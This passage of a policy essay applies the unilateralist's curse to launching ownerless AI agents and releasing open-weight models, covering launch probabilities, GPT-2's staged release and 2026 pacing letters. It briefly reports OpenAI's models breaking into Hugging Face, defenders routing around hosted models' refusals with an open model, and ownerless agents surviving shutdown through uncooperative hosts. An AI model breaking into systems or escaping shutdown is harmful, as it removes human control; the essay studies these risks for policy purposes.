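| Chance within 20 years | 86.5% | over 99.9% |

A launch is very likely in the long run with either group, but with the smaller group society would have, on average, nine more years to prepare. That is far longer than any estimate of closed models' lead over open ones. Reducing the number of people who can launch, or their willingness to, is therefore worthwhile even if it only delays a launch.

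The number of launches can also change greatly while the chance of at least one launch barely changes. The next table covers 1,000 independent actors over a fixed period. Its last column assumes that only one launched agent in a hundred establishes itself, while the others run out of money or get caught.

| Each actor's chance of launching | Chance of at least one launch | Expected launches | Chance that at least one agent takes hold |
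|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 100 | 63.2% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 10 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 63.2% | 1 | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.1% |

Cutting each actor's chance of launching from 10% to 1% would prevent 90 of the expected 100 launches and reduce the chance of a lasting agent from about two in three to one in ten. The cut would still look useless to someone who asked only whether any launch would happen.

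Only the first launch matters if a single agent can do nearly all the harm. To do that, the agent would have to survive reliably and multiply until it had taken all the income available to agents of its kind. A second launch would then add little, because no income would be left for the new agent. In that case, the useful goals are to delay the first launch and to prepare for it.

The number of launches matters if each agent does a limited amount of harm, for example through fraud, or if the authorities can deal with only so many at once. Investigators who can trace and stop twenty agents a year could cope with ten launches but not with a hundred. The number also matters when most agents fail, as they have so far, because each launch is another chance for one to succeed.

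A launcher will normally use the best model available to download, so an agent launched in five years will probably be much more capable than one launched today. Discouraging launches without limiting which weights developers publish could therefore delay the first agent but make it more dangerous, although defenders would also have better tools by then. Withholding the weights of the most capable models would limit the agent's ability whenever it was launched. More launches also make an exceptional agent more likely. If the agents' abilities follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred about 2.5.

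Believing that a launch is coming anyway can affect the outcome. Someone who believes it may feel free to go ahead, expecting the world to end up in the same place. If 1,000 other actors would each launch at a rate of 0.001 a year, going ahead today would bring the first launch forward by a year on average, or by ten years if there were only 100 others. Going ahead would also add one more agent. If many people reasoned this way, the rate would rise above 0.001 and the first launch would come sooner.

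## When restraint does harm

Restraint can also do harm, because some of the steps that cautious people refuse would have done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off if everyone had followed their principle of conformity. Mavericks and dissidents began much of what people now regard as progress, often against the wishes of their contemporaries and of powerful institutions.

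### The historical objection

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, an American military analyst who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents showing how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Many officials had the clearance to read them, and presumably most thought a leak would do harm. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those officials, he would have expected to lose it, so under the principle he should have kept quiet. In their 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues also discuss the "embarrassing" implication that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped arguing that the Earth moves around the Sun.

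"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers several replies. People may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right, especially if the successes were rarer than the failures but more dramatic. Whether the principle forbids an action also depends on who gets a vote. Ellsberg's colleagues opposed the leak, but the American public might have supported it. That reply defends the principle in Ellsberg's case but makes it vaguer, since almost anyone planning to act alone can think of some group that would approve.

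Another reply is that the unilateralist's curse may have offset a second fault, excessive deference. If scholars in past centuries were far too deferential, the curse pushed them towards a sensible level of independence, and curing it alone would have made things worse. The 2013 version compares this to wearing a new boot on one foot and an old moccasin on the other. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that deference has weakened in science since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win honours for originality. If so, the curse does more damage today than in Galileo's time.

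The 2013 version adds that humanity may have been lucky. A gambler who bets irrationally usually loses over many rounds, unless all the bets depend on the same thing. Centuries of defiance by inventors may amount to a single bet that science would turn out well. The historical record fits both this explanation and the one in which two faults cancelled out. If humanity was lucky, the principle was right all along, but if the faults cancelled out, people should adopt it only where excessive deference has disappeared.

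David Hornbein (2020) takes the objection further in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He argues that a general rule of conformity would add to the many forces that already hold people back, including the habit of agreeing with a group, loyalty to friends, punishments ranging from prison to a lost promotion, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. In fields that call for caution, such as weapons technology, he thinks the dangers are widely understood and well-meaning loners are a minor part of the problem. He concludes that anyone who wants to stop a project should describe the specific harm it would do.

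Hornbein's historical examples are less convincing than this argument. Oskar Schindler rescued people from the Nazis and Harriet Tubman rescued people from slaveholders, and neither the Nazis nor the slaveholders were making honest estimates of the common good. A commenter on the post makes a similar point about Galileo and Ellsberg, arguing that the Church had different values and that many of Ellsberg's colleagues had taken part in what the papers exposed. The curse concerns people who share a goal, so these cases do little to refute it. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies, is a better example, because the doctors who rejected his advice also wanted their patients to live. But hand-washing was reversible, since a hospital could try it on one ward and give it up if it failed. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, decided in 1983 that a warning of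 an American missile attack was a false alarm, but he used his own judgment to avoid an irreversible step, not to launch something.

Whether acting independently is better than deferring also depends on whom people would defer to. In the same group of five, 57.8% of harmful initiatives worth −1 go ahead if each member acts alone, but only 3.1% do under a majority vote. The vote would also block 3.1% of good initiatives worth +1, almost all of which would go ahead if members acted alone. Acting alone would therefore do better only if good initiatives were more than about 18 times as common as harmful ones.

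Now suppose the alternative is an authority that stops 90% of harmful initiatives but also half of the good ones. Acting alone then gives better results once good initiatives are about as common as harmful ones. Hornbein's objection is therefore strong when deference means obeying an authority like the Church in Galileo's day, but weak when it means consulting well-informed people who share the same goal.

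### Leaking a document and launching an agent

Ellsberg's example does little to justify releasing an autonomous agent. Leaking a document and releasing an agent are both hard to undo, since nobody could have made readers forget the Pentagon Papers. But a document does nothing until people read it and decide how to respond. Another commenter on Hornbein's post, discussing the printing press, observes that writing spreads only with the consent of an audience. A self-sovereign agent keeps acting whether or not anyone consents. Ellsberg could also read every page before he leaked it, while the maker of an agent that revises its own strategies can't know what it will do in a year.

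Widening the imaginary vote to include outsiders strengthens Ellsberg's case, because he gave them information that a small group had kept from them. It probably weakens the case for launching an autonomous agent, because a launch exposes outsiders to a risk. Ellsberg's example is a much better fit for an employee who reveals that an AI company has hidden a dangerous test result.

Some commenters disagree about whether technology has changed so much that old lessons are no longer safe to follow. One, who says that unilateral action is good "until it suddenly isn't", argues that someone else would soon have invented the machine gun if its inventor had not, but that a future invention might permanently decide humanity's fate. Others answer that every age has thought itself exceptional. That is a fair answer to a general fear of new technology, but a weaker one to concerns about a particular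 agent, because people can check who holds its wallet, where its model runs and whether anyone could stop it.

Waiting is more valuable when a launch could do permanent harm. Suppose that a launch has a 75% chance of bringing a benefit worth 1 a year and a 25% chance of doing permanent harm worth L, and that a year of research would show which to expect. Waiting a year gives up 0.75 in expected benefit and avoids 0.25L in expected harm, so it is worthwhile if L is greater than 3, or three years of benefit. If the maker could switch the agent off at the first sign of trouble, L would be small, and a launch might be the best way to find out whether the agent is harmful. Waiting is harder to justify when the benefit is urgent, as it would be for an agent that helped to deliver medicines during an epidemic.

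### Who can block a good release

Restraint does most harm when one actor can impose it on everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate these "spoiler" cases with a Norse myth. The ruler of the underworld agrees to free the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses, so he stays in the underworld. Their modern example is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, but others may reflect an honest judgment that a resolution would do harm. The United States defended its 2011 veto of a resolution on Israeli settlements by saying that the text would impede peace talks.

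The mathematics of vetoes is the same as for harmful launches, with the signs reversed. If five members make independent errors and each vetoes whatever looks harmful, they will block a resolution worth +1 in 57.8% of cases. Twenty members would block it in 96.8% of cases.

A cautious AI developer cannot veto the release of a capability, because others with similar models can still publish theirs. If the developer is ahead of everyone else, its refusal to publish delays public access until an open-weight model catches up, which has recently taken months. The same is true of releasing agent software and launching agents, so when developers have similar abilities, one developer's excessive caution does little harm.

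Governments can do much more. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The order gave no details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said it had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Fortune (2026) reported that access returned about two weeks later.

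One authority had blocked a product with hundreds of millions of users. Anthropic has an interest in calling that a mistake, and the government did not set out its evidence in the order, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the caution was excessive. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. The order took effect within hours because Anthropic hosted the models, whereas it could not have recalled the weights if it had published them.

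A supplier can also act as a spoiler by accident. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. Its security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the records contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards treated these as a sign of misuse. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers. This was a single incident, and nobody has measured how often safeguards obstruct defenders in this way. A supplier can block everyone only if its customers have no alternative, and here one usable open model was enough to get around the refusals of every hosted provider the team had tried.

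AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the best models closed would force workers and public agencies to rent their tools from a handful of companies. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on strong evidence of a risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Such measures include banks blocking suspicious payments and suppliers controlling the ingredients of weapons.

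That argument's claim that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages was plausible in August 2025, but it is weaker now because UK AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability the following April. The worry about dependence has held up better, since the June order showed how suddenly customers can lose a hosted model.

### Marginal risk

Refusing to publish a model prevents harm only if people could not do the same harm without it. The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do by other means. This risk can be low even when a model has a dangerous capability, if that capability is already widely available.

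OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, had a score comparable to those of leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. By this measure, withholding it would have kept little from anyone who could download the others. According to Zhang, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, which would have been a reason to withhold it if no comparable open-weight models had been available.

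This test can miss a large increase in risk that builds up from many small ones. If ten developers in turn publish models that each raise the risk by 5%, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but the risk ends up 63% higher.

Marginal risk also depends on who would use the model. A spy agency that has already stolen a closed model gains nothing when the developer publishes it, while a teenager with no other access gains a great deal. Anyone estimating marginal risk therefore has to specify whose abilities the release would increase.

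### Whom withholding delays

Commey has modelled this mathematically. When a developer withholds a powerful AI model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers or use a foreign model. Defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, often have fewer ways to get a substitute. If the adversaries get one faster, withholding the model mainly holds back the defenders.

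In the model, adversaries obtain an adequate substitute at a rate λS and defenders at a rate λD, so their average waits are 1/λS and 1/λD years. The chance that a group is still waiting after t years is e^(−λt), with λ standing for that group's rate. Publishing the weights gives everybody access at once, which changes nothing for those who would have had a substitute by then. If the AI model adds an amount q to the capability of anyone who can use it, publication raises a group's expected capability at time t by

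q·e^(−λt).

Commey uses illustrative starting values, rather than measured ones, of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. These correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months.

| Time after the decision | Added to adversaries | Added to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.62q | 0.70q |
| 1 year | 0.39q | 0.50q |
| 2 years | 0.15q | 0.25q |

With these rates, release always adds more to defenders, because more of them would otherwise still be waiting. This assumes that the AI model is equally useful to both groups. If the model is 28% more useful to adversaries, they gain as much as defenders at one year. The rates could also be the other way round. With λS at 0.2 and λD at 1.5, release adds 0.82q to adversaries after a year and only 0.22q to defenders.

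Even when defenders gain more than adversaries, release can do more harm than good. Opportunists, such as a bored teenager or a petty fraudster, have almost no way to get a substitute, so their λ is close to zero and release adds nearly the full q to their capability. Suppose that a unit of capability does as much harm in an adversary's hands as it prevents in a defender's. At one year, defenders gain 0.50q and adversaries 0.39q, a difference of 0.11q. If a unit does more than about 11% as much harm in an opportunist's hands, the harm from opportunists outweighs that net benefit. Release may also cause a permanent loss, since nobody can recall the weights.

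Commey then adds these effects, along with benefits such as privacy and competition, and compares four policies. A developer can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish it at once with safeguards, or publish it with minimal restrictions. The safeguards have some value even though experts can remove them, because they may deter opportunists who lack the skill or won't make the effort.

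Each policy comes out best for some values of the inputs. Minimal restrictions work best when there is very little opportunistic misuse to deter, publication with safeguards when misuse is moderate, and giving defenders access first when misuse is higher. Controlled access works best when misuse is severe and adversaries are slow to find substitutes.

Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of inputs, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures depend on the ranges of values that Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, the share for controlled access rose to 32.3%, close to the 33.4% for publication with safeguards. An advocate of any of the four options could find assumptions to support it. The model's practical use is to identify which facts would settle the argument.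 Commey lists several that nobody has measured, including how long adversaries and defenders take to find substitutes.

### Giving defenders a head start

Letting defenders go first can provide the benefits of release with less of the danger, but only if they use their early access to put protections in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights.

Suppose that selected defenders finish at a rate μ, so they take 1/μ years on average, and that the developer publishes after τ years. The chance that they finish within a very short time dt around time t is μe^(−μt)dt. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−λS·t). Commey multiplies the two and adds up the results from the start of the window to its end:

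∫₀^τ μe^(−(μ+λS)t) dt = μ/(μ+λS) · (1 − e^(−(μ+λS)τ)).

The first factor is the chance that defenders beat adversaries if they have unlimited time. The second reduces that chance to allow for the deadline.

If defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λS = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time. The first factor is 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the second is 98.9%. Extending the head start indefinitely would barely help, because the adversaries would already have a substitute. With Commey's starting values, where defenders take about five months and adversaries about thirteen, a one-year head start succeeds 70% of the time.

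Anthropic tried something like this with a hosted model in April 2026, when it began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find flaws in important software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The number of flaws that attackers exploited neither rose nor fell, which is good evidence that the extra disclosures did no harm but weaker evidence that the public became safer.

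Volunteers who maintain free software seem to have had more trouble keeping up. Anthropic keeps a public list of the flaws found in such software. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings on the list, only 217 of them marked "fixed". Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the list excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products.

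The two accounts are therefore compatible. A company with a large security staff has a high μ, while a volunteer who receives hundreds of reports may have a very low one. The same deadline could give the company ample time and the volunteer almost none. Paying volunteers to make repairs might do more good than extending the deadline.

### The 2026 dispute over openness and defence

The American technology industry publicly debated the same question in July 2026. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter signed by companies that support open-weight AI, argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to detect and simulate attacks. It also argues that open models let many teams look for flaws, whereas closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". The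 signatories accept that developers lose control of published weights, but say that prohibition is the wrong response.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, reports that Anthropic was soon the only major AI laboratory that had not signed. She adds that the company had made much the same case for itself in June, when the government shut down its models.

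Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement on Anthropic's website. He denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models and agreed that they widen access and strengthen competition. But he rejected the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. He wants mandatory testing of both open and closed models to settle such questions.

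The two sides are closer than the publicity suggested. The signatories say that openness "may be" one of the most important routes to safety, not that it always favours defenders. Most of their examples come from software, where their case is strongest because a defender can use the same model as an attacker to find the same flaw, and one repair can protect millions of computers. Hugging Face's experience with GLM 5.2 supports them. A published biological model would not give defenders an equally quick remedy, because they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

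By Commey's formula, the chance that a one-year head start succeeds would fall from 70% to 26% if defenders needed two years instead of five months, as they might for a vaccine. A low chance of success is a reason to keep such a model closed, or to leave the dangerous knowledge out of its training data. It is not a reason to publish immediately, because that would give defenders no head start.

Project Glasswing also weakens one step in the signatories' argument. Defenders do need capable models, but a developer can supply them without publishing the weights. However, somebody must choose who counts as a defender, and Mosk found that this choice left a gap in software security between firms in different countries. A small hospital or a foreign company may wait a long time for access.

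Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia and Microsoft sell the computing that open models run on. Commey notes that a developer's interests can bias its judgment either way, because withholding a model protects subscription revenue, and publishing one can win customers for other products while leaving outsiders to suffer the harm from misuse. This is a reason to give little weight to either side's general assurances and more to results from particular fields.

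### When the thing released is a running agent

All these arguments for openness concern tools that people use, such as published weights and agent software. They apply much less to an agent that runs without an owner.

Defenders gain little when someone launches an autonomous agent that nobody controls. A security team can download a model and use it to search for flaws in the team's own software, but it cannot direct an uncontrolled agent to do the same. To learn how such agents behave, the team can build one and study it on a sealed network. In Commey's terms, the launch adds almost nothing to defenders' q, however long they would otherwise have waited for a substitute.

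Launching a second agent also usually adds more risk than publishing a second model of similar ability. "Someone else has already done it" is therefore a poor defence for launching an agent, though a reasonable one for publishing a model.

Restraint also does less harm because an agent with an owner can do most of the good that an ownerless one could. It can write software, answer questions or run a charity, and someone can correct it when it goes wrong. But some makers, like Costanza's, intend the lack of control itself as a warning.

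The best argument for giving up control is that nobody can then be forced to switch the agent off. An agent that delivered uncensored news in a dictatorship would be more dependable if the government could not arrest its owner or threaten its supplier. It would also address the signatories' own concern about single points of failure. But a maker could secure much of this benefit without abandoning the agent. Five trusted people in different countries could hold keys, with any three able to stop the agent. One government would then find it hard to silence the agent, and the group could still correct a mistake.

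Restraint can also do harm after a launch, because a single spoiler can prevent the shutdown of an agent with many copies. If twelve companies host copies, all of them have to act, and any one that refuses can keep the agent running. Even if each company independently complies 95% of the time, the chance that all twelve do is 0.95¹², or 54%. A company that refuses need not be malicious. It may doubt that the agent has broken any law, or believe, as whoever launched the agent may have, that it does more good than harm.

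## Norms among those able to release

People who could release an agent can agree beforehand on how to decide, which can prevent rash launches while blocking few good ones. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity that gives such agreements their goal. It applies to anyone who acts for the common good and could launch or block something that affects a whole group. Such a person should become less likely to act alone, by enough that if everyone did the same, the curse would no longer make the group act too often or too rarely.

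Each actor can follow the principle privately by demanding stronger evidence before launching. The other ways of following it involve other people.

### Ways to follow the principle

Actors can start by pooling information, since they may disagree only because some of them have seen evidence that others have not. The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational people cannot disagree if they begin with the same beliefs and their conclusions are common knowledge among them. Real people begin with different beliefs, so they may still disagree after sharing all their evidence. They may also be unable to find one another. Sharing the evidence can itself be dangerous, for example when it includes instructions for building the thing they are deciding whether to release.

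If disagreement remains, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors keep their opinions but give up some of their freedom to act on them. Their slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought." They offer three norms of this kind:

- Defer to existing laws or customs, if the curse would disappear when everyone did so.
- Promote a majority vote among those able to act, accept the result and encourage others to accept it.
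- If no vote is possible, act only if you judge that a majority would approve.

Norms can work without legal force. In the early 2000s, two studies appeared that some people thought could help makers of biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for easily misused information, though an author who disagreed could still look for a journal outside the group.

To show that even an absurd norm can lift the curse, Bostrom and colleagues also describe one in which the tallest person able to act decides for everybody. Without the norm, the most optimistic person decides. Height has nothing to do with optimism, so the tallest person's estimate is no more likely to be too high than anyone else's. The norm doesn't protect the group against the tallest person's mistakes, and hardly anyone would accept it.

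The table compares these rules for five actors whose errors are independent and follow a bell curve. It also includes a rule in which an actor who favours a launch asks one of the others, chosen at random, and goes ahead only if that actor agrees.

| Rule that all five follow | Harmful launch happens (V = −1) | Good launch missed (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own judgment | 57.8% | 0.01% |
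| The tallest decides | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Launch only if one other person agrees | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Pool all estimates and act on the average | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Asking one other person requires no meeting or institution, and it removes most of the danger, but only if that person's opinion is independent. An actor gains much less by asking a friend who shares the same enthusiasms. Even pooling everyone's estimates works less well when people make the same mistakes. If half of each actor's error is common to all five, acting on the average estimate leads to the harmful launch 9.8% of the time, rather than 1.3%.

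An imagined vote is less reliable than a real one. Suppose an actor starts out neutral, forms a favourable estimate and knows nothing about the others' views. The actor's best guess is that the others' estimates are favourable too, so the imagined vote approves every launch the actor already wanted. The norm helps only people who have some evidence that they are unusually optimistic. Someone planning to launch an ownerless agent can get that evidence by describing the plan to a few people who work on similar systems.

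### Who belongs in the vote

Under the voting norms, only people who could carry out the initiative get a vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this group is often easy to identify, but they see several reasons to enlarge or shrink it.

One reason to enlarge the voting group is that people who think an initiative is harmful may never acquire the means to carry it out. Suppose twenty engineers consider building a self-sovereign agent whose launch would be worth −1. On average, about three of them will overestimate its value enough to favour it. If only those three build it, a vote among people able to launch it will be unanimously in favour, even though the original twenty would have rejected it by 17 to 3.

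This distortion is greatest when an agent takes months of dedicated work to build. It shrinks when anyone with a downloaded model and some standard software can launch one, because the group then includes many people who acquired the means for other purposes. That group is also too large and scattered to hold a vote.

Another possibility is to let everyone who is competent to judge vote. That would include security researchers and economists who have no plans to release an agent. But somebody would have to decide who counts as competent, and the people who know most about a new kind of agent often work for companies that hope to sell it.

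There are moral as well as practical reasons to include those affected. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors, two of whom favour an initiative that would affect millions of people, almost all of whom think it harmful. A two-to-one vote among the actors hardly settles whether they may go ahead. An agent that trades, sells services and moves between countries could affect people almost anywhere, so whoever releases it could not poll them all. Elected governments are an imperfect substitute, but they answer to far more of the people at risk than a group of developers does.

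There is also a case for excluding those who would ignore the result, like the fifth nation in the climate example. That nation would influence the others' decisions without giving up any freedom of its own, and excluding it would give nations a reason to commit to accepting the result.

Much of the difficulty disappears if the people who decide whether to release an agent can differ from those who must comply. A norm must cover everyone able to release an agent, because any one of them can defeat it. But that group need not decide alone, and it has a weak claim to do so when most of the risk falls on outsiders.

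### GPT-2 in 2019

AI researchers tried to create a norm of this kind in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that wrote more fluent text than earlier models. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others and automate spam and abuse, so it published only the smallest version, about a twelfth of the full size.

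Withholding a model broke with custom. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based partly on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, explains that researchers normally share the software behind a published paper so that others can check and extend the work. Once a paper is out, its authors can expect others to cite them, but they have no right to stop anyone from using the method. OpenAI had described how it built GPT-2, so it could ask others not to publish a copy but could not forbid it.

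The company adopted what it called staged release. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. It used the time between releases to study misuse and let others work on detecting machine-written text. The plan could work only if nobody else published an equivalent model first.

In early June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full-sized model, mostly with computing power that Google lends to researchers for free, and would publish it on 1 July. He explained his reasons and invited people to respond. Within about a week, after talking to OpenAI staff and others, he announced that he would keep the model private.

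Leahy changed his mind mainly because of an argument about precedent. In his essay *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, he explained that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then. If others immediately undid one laboratory's caution, the next laboratory would have less reason to be careful. Leahy could accept this without believing that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. His copy was also weaker than the original, so publishing it would have done less than he had expected.

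Other researchers cooperated too. To study how to detect fake news written by AI, a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model similar in size to GPT-2 that generated it. The team at first gave the largest version only to researchers who applied. On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet made a full-sized version public.

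Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published theirs. They had adapted Grover's code and used about $50,000 worth of free computing from Google. They argued that withholding their model would protect nobody for long because others could easily repeat the work, and that researchers needed large models to detect the text such models produce. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger language model. OpenAI released its own full model in November.

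Persuasion therefore kept models of this size from the public for about six months. It worked on a student who had announced his plan in advance and wanted to hear objections, but failed when two graduates weighed similar considerations and reached a different conclusion. One would expect this from the unilateralist's curse in a group of that size. If six groups each have a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all six hold back is only 53%.

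Shevlane finds that this and later attempts to control how researchers share AI had some minor successes, but progress was slow overall. Individual researchers resisted, as did the institutions that reformers were trying to change. Publishing at a leading conference earns a researcher status and helps with jobs and promotions, so a norm against publishing has to compete with those rewards every time someone finishes a model.

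The harms that OpenAI feared did not appear on any visible scale in 2019, and the company reported no strong evidence of misuse when it published the full model. By then, withholding that model denied people very little, because a version half its size was already public and produced text that was almost as credible. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version.

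This supports Gokaslan and Cohen's judgment about GPT-2 more than OpenAI's. It is weaker evidence about the norm, which Leahy wanted in place for later, more dangerous models. Caution over a model that proves fairly harmless may even weaken such a norm by making researchers take the next warning less seriously. Leahy himself did not give up open publication, and in 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that published the weights of models patterned on GPT-3.

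### Why the DNA moratorium held

Biologists had managed a more successful pause 45 years earlier. In the early 1970s, some of the researchers developing recombinant DNA techniques, which join genetic material from different organisms, began to worry that they might create a dangerous microbe. In 1971, after colleagues objected, the biochemist Paul Berg postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium.

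In mid-1974 Berg and other leading American researchers called for a moratorium. As Bostrom and colleagues recount, it held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. The pause lasted only slightly longer than the one achieved by persuasion with GPT-2, but it ended by joint decision rather than because someone broke it.

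The small number of laboratories probably mattered most. Few could use the technique because it was new and needed skill and specialised materials. If each participant has a 99% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all of them keep it is about 90% for ten participants but less than 1 in 20,000 for a thousand. A norm that works well among laboratories could therefore fail among people who download a model, even if each person were as reliable as a laboratory.

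The biologists could also see what the others were doing. They exchanged materials, attended the same meetings and trained one another's students. An academic scientist would have gained little from a secret experiment, because the reward came from publishing it, and publication would have revealed the breach. The same colleagues also reviewed their papers, grant applications and job applications, which gave them a further reason to comply.

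The request was also modest. It covered particular kinds of experiment, and the researchers had planned a conference to reconsider it, so someone who thought the danger was exaggerated lost only months of work by complying.

AI researchers in 2019 met some of these conditions. Only a handful of groups had reproduced GPT-2, and most of them were in contact with OpenAI. However, their shared careers encouraged release, because the field rewarded people for publishing their models.

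Many people could launch a self-sovereign agent today, and they may not know who the others are. A launcher can use a false name and rent a server with cryptocurrency, and the agent can earn money without its maker taking public credit. Launchers also come from different professions. An artist who releases agents as a performance does not need a good reference from a computer scientist, and a trader who releases them for profit may not care about the opinion of either.

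A norm could still influence some launchers. The makers of Automaton and Costanza used their own names and defended their projects in public, and others told Dean Ball about their plans to release swarms. A norm of advance notice would suit such people. They would describe the agent, explain how it could be stopped and wait a few weeks for objections, as Leahy did. Buterin criticized Automaton after the software was public, but with advance notice his criticism would have come while it could still affect the decision. The norm would not stop launchers who want to cause harm, since they would either stay silent or enjoy the attention.

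### The coordination attempts of 2026

The largest recent attempts at coordination concern the companies that build advanced models. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several of these companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI systems might soon automate AI research, and that new systems' abilities could then grow faster than people's capacity to understand or control them.

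The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They don't ask anyone to slow down immediately, which helped people with different views to sign. Ball, who now works at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that failing to plan for one would be negligent.

An early copy of the letter had 1,171 signatures. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) reports nearly 1,400 by mid-September. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reproduces a first-day count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory, DeepMind. That was about 10%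 of Anthropic's workforce and 3% of OpenAI's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the one conspicuous absence.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the letter's mild wording hid how serious the danger was. Mowshowitz agreed in part, but thought stronger language would have lost the letter too many signatures. Anyone who drafts a norm for launching agents faces the same choice between strong wording and broad support, because the norm has to be acceptable to the least worried people it covers.

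The signatories mainly describe a race. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who co-founded EleutherAI with Leahy, wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." Companies would still fear falling behind even if they had better evidence of the danger.

A company can still pause for its own reasons. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face incident had forced the company to pause training its models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a longer slowdown by one company would mostly give its competitors time to catch up.

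In September the heads of the companies went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in model capabilities so that safety work could keep up. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

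Leicht points out that companies that endorse a slower pace would first have to agree on what to limit, which could be the abilities of their models, the computing power they use or the share of that power they devote to new systems. They would also need a way to check compliance. Amodei suggests placing independent evaluators inside each company, with access to its unreleased models and internal records. In the 1970s, biologists could learn much of what their rivals were doing in the normal course of their work. AI companies keep their best models secret, so they would have to set up ways to make their work visible, and Singer warns that the methods for this are still immature.

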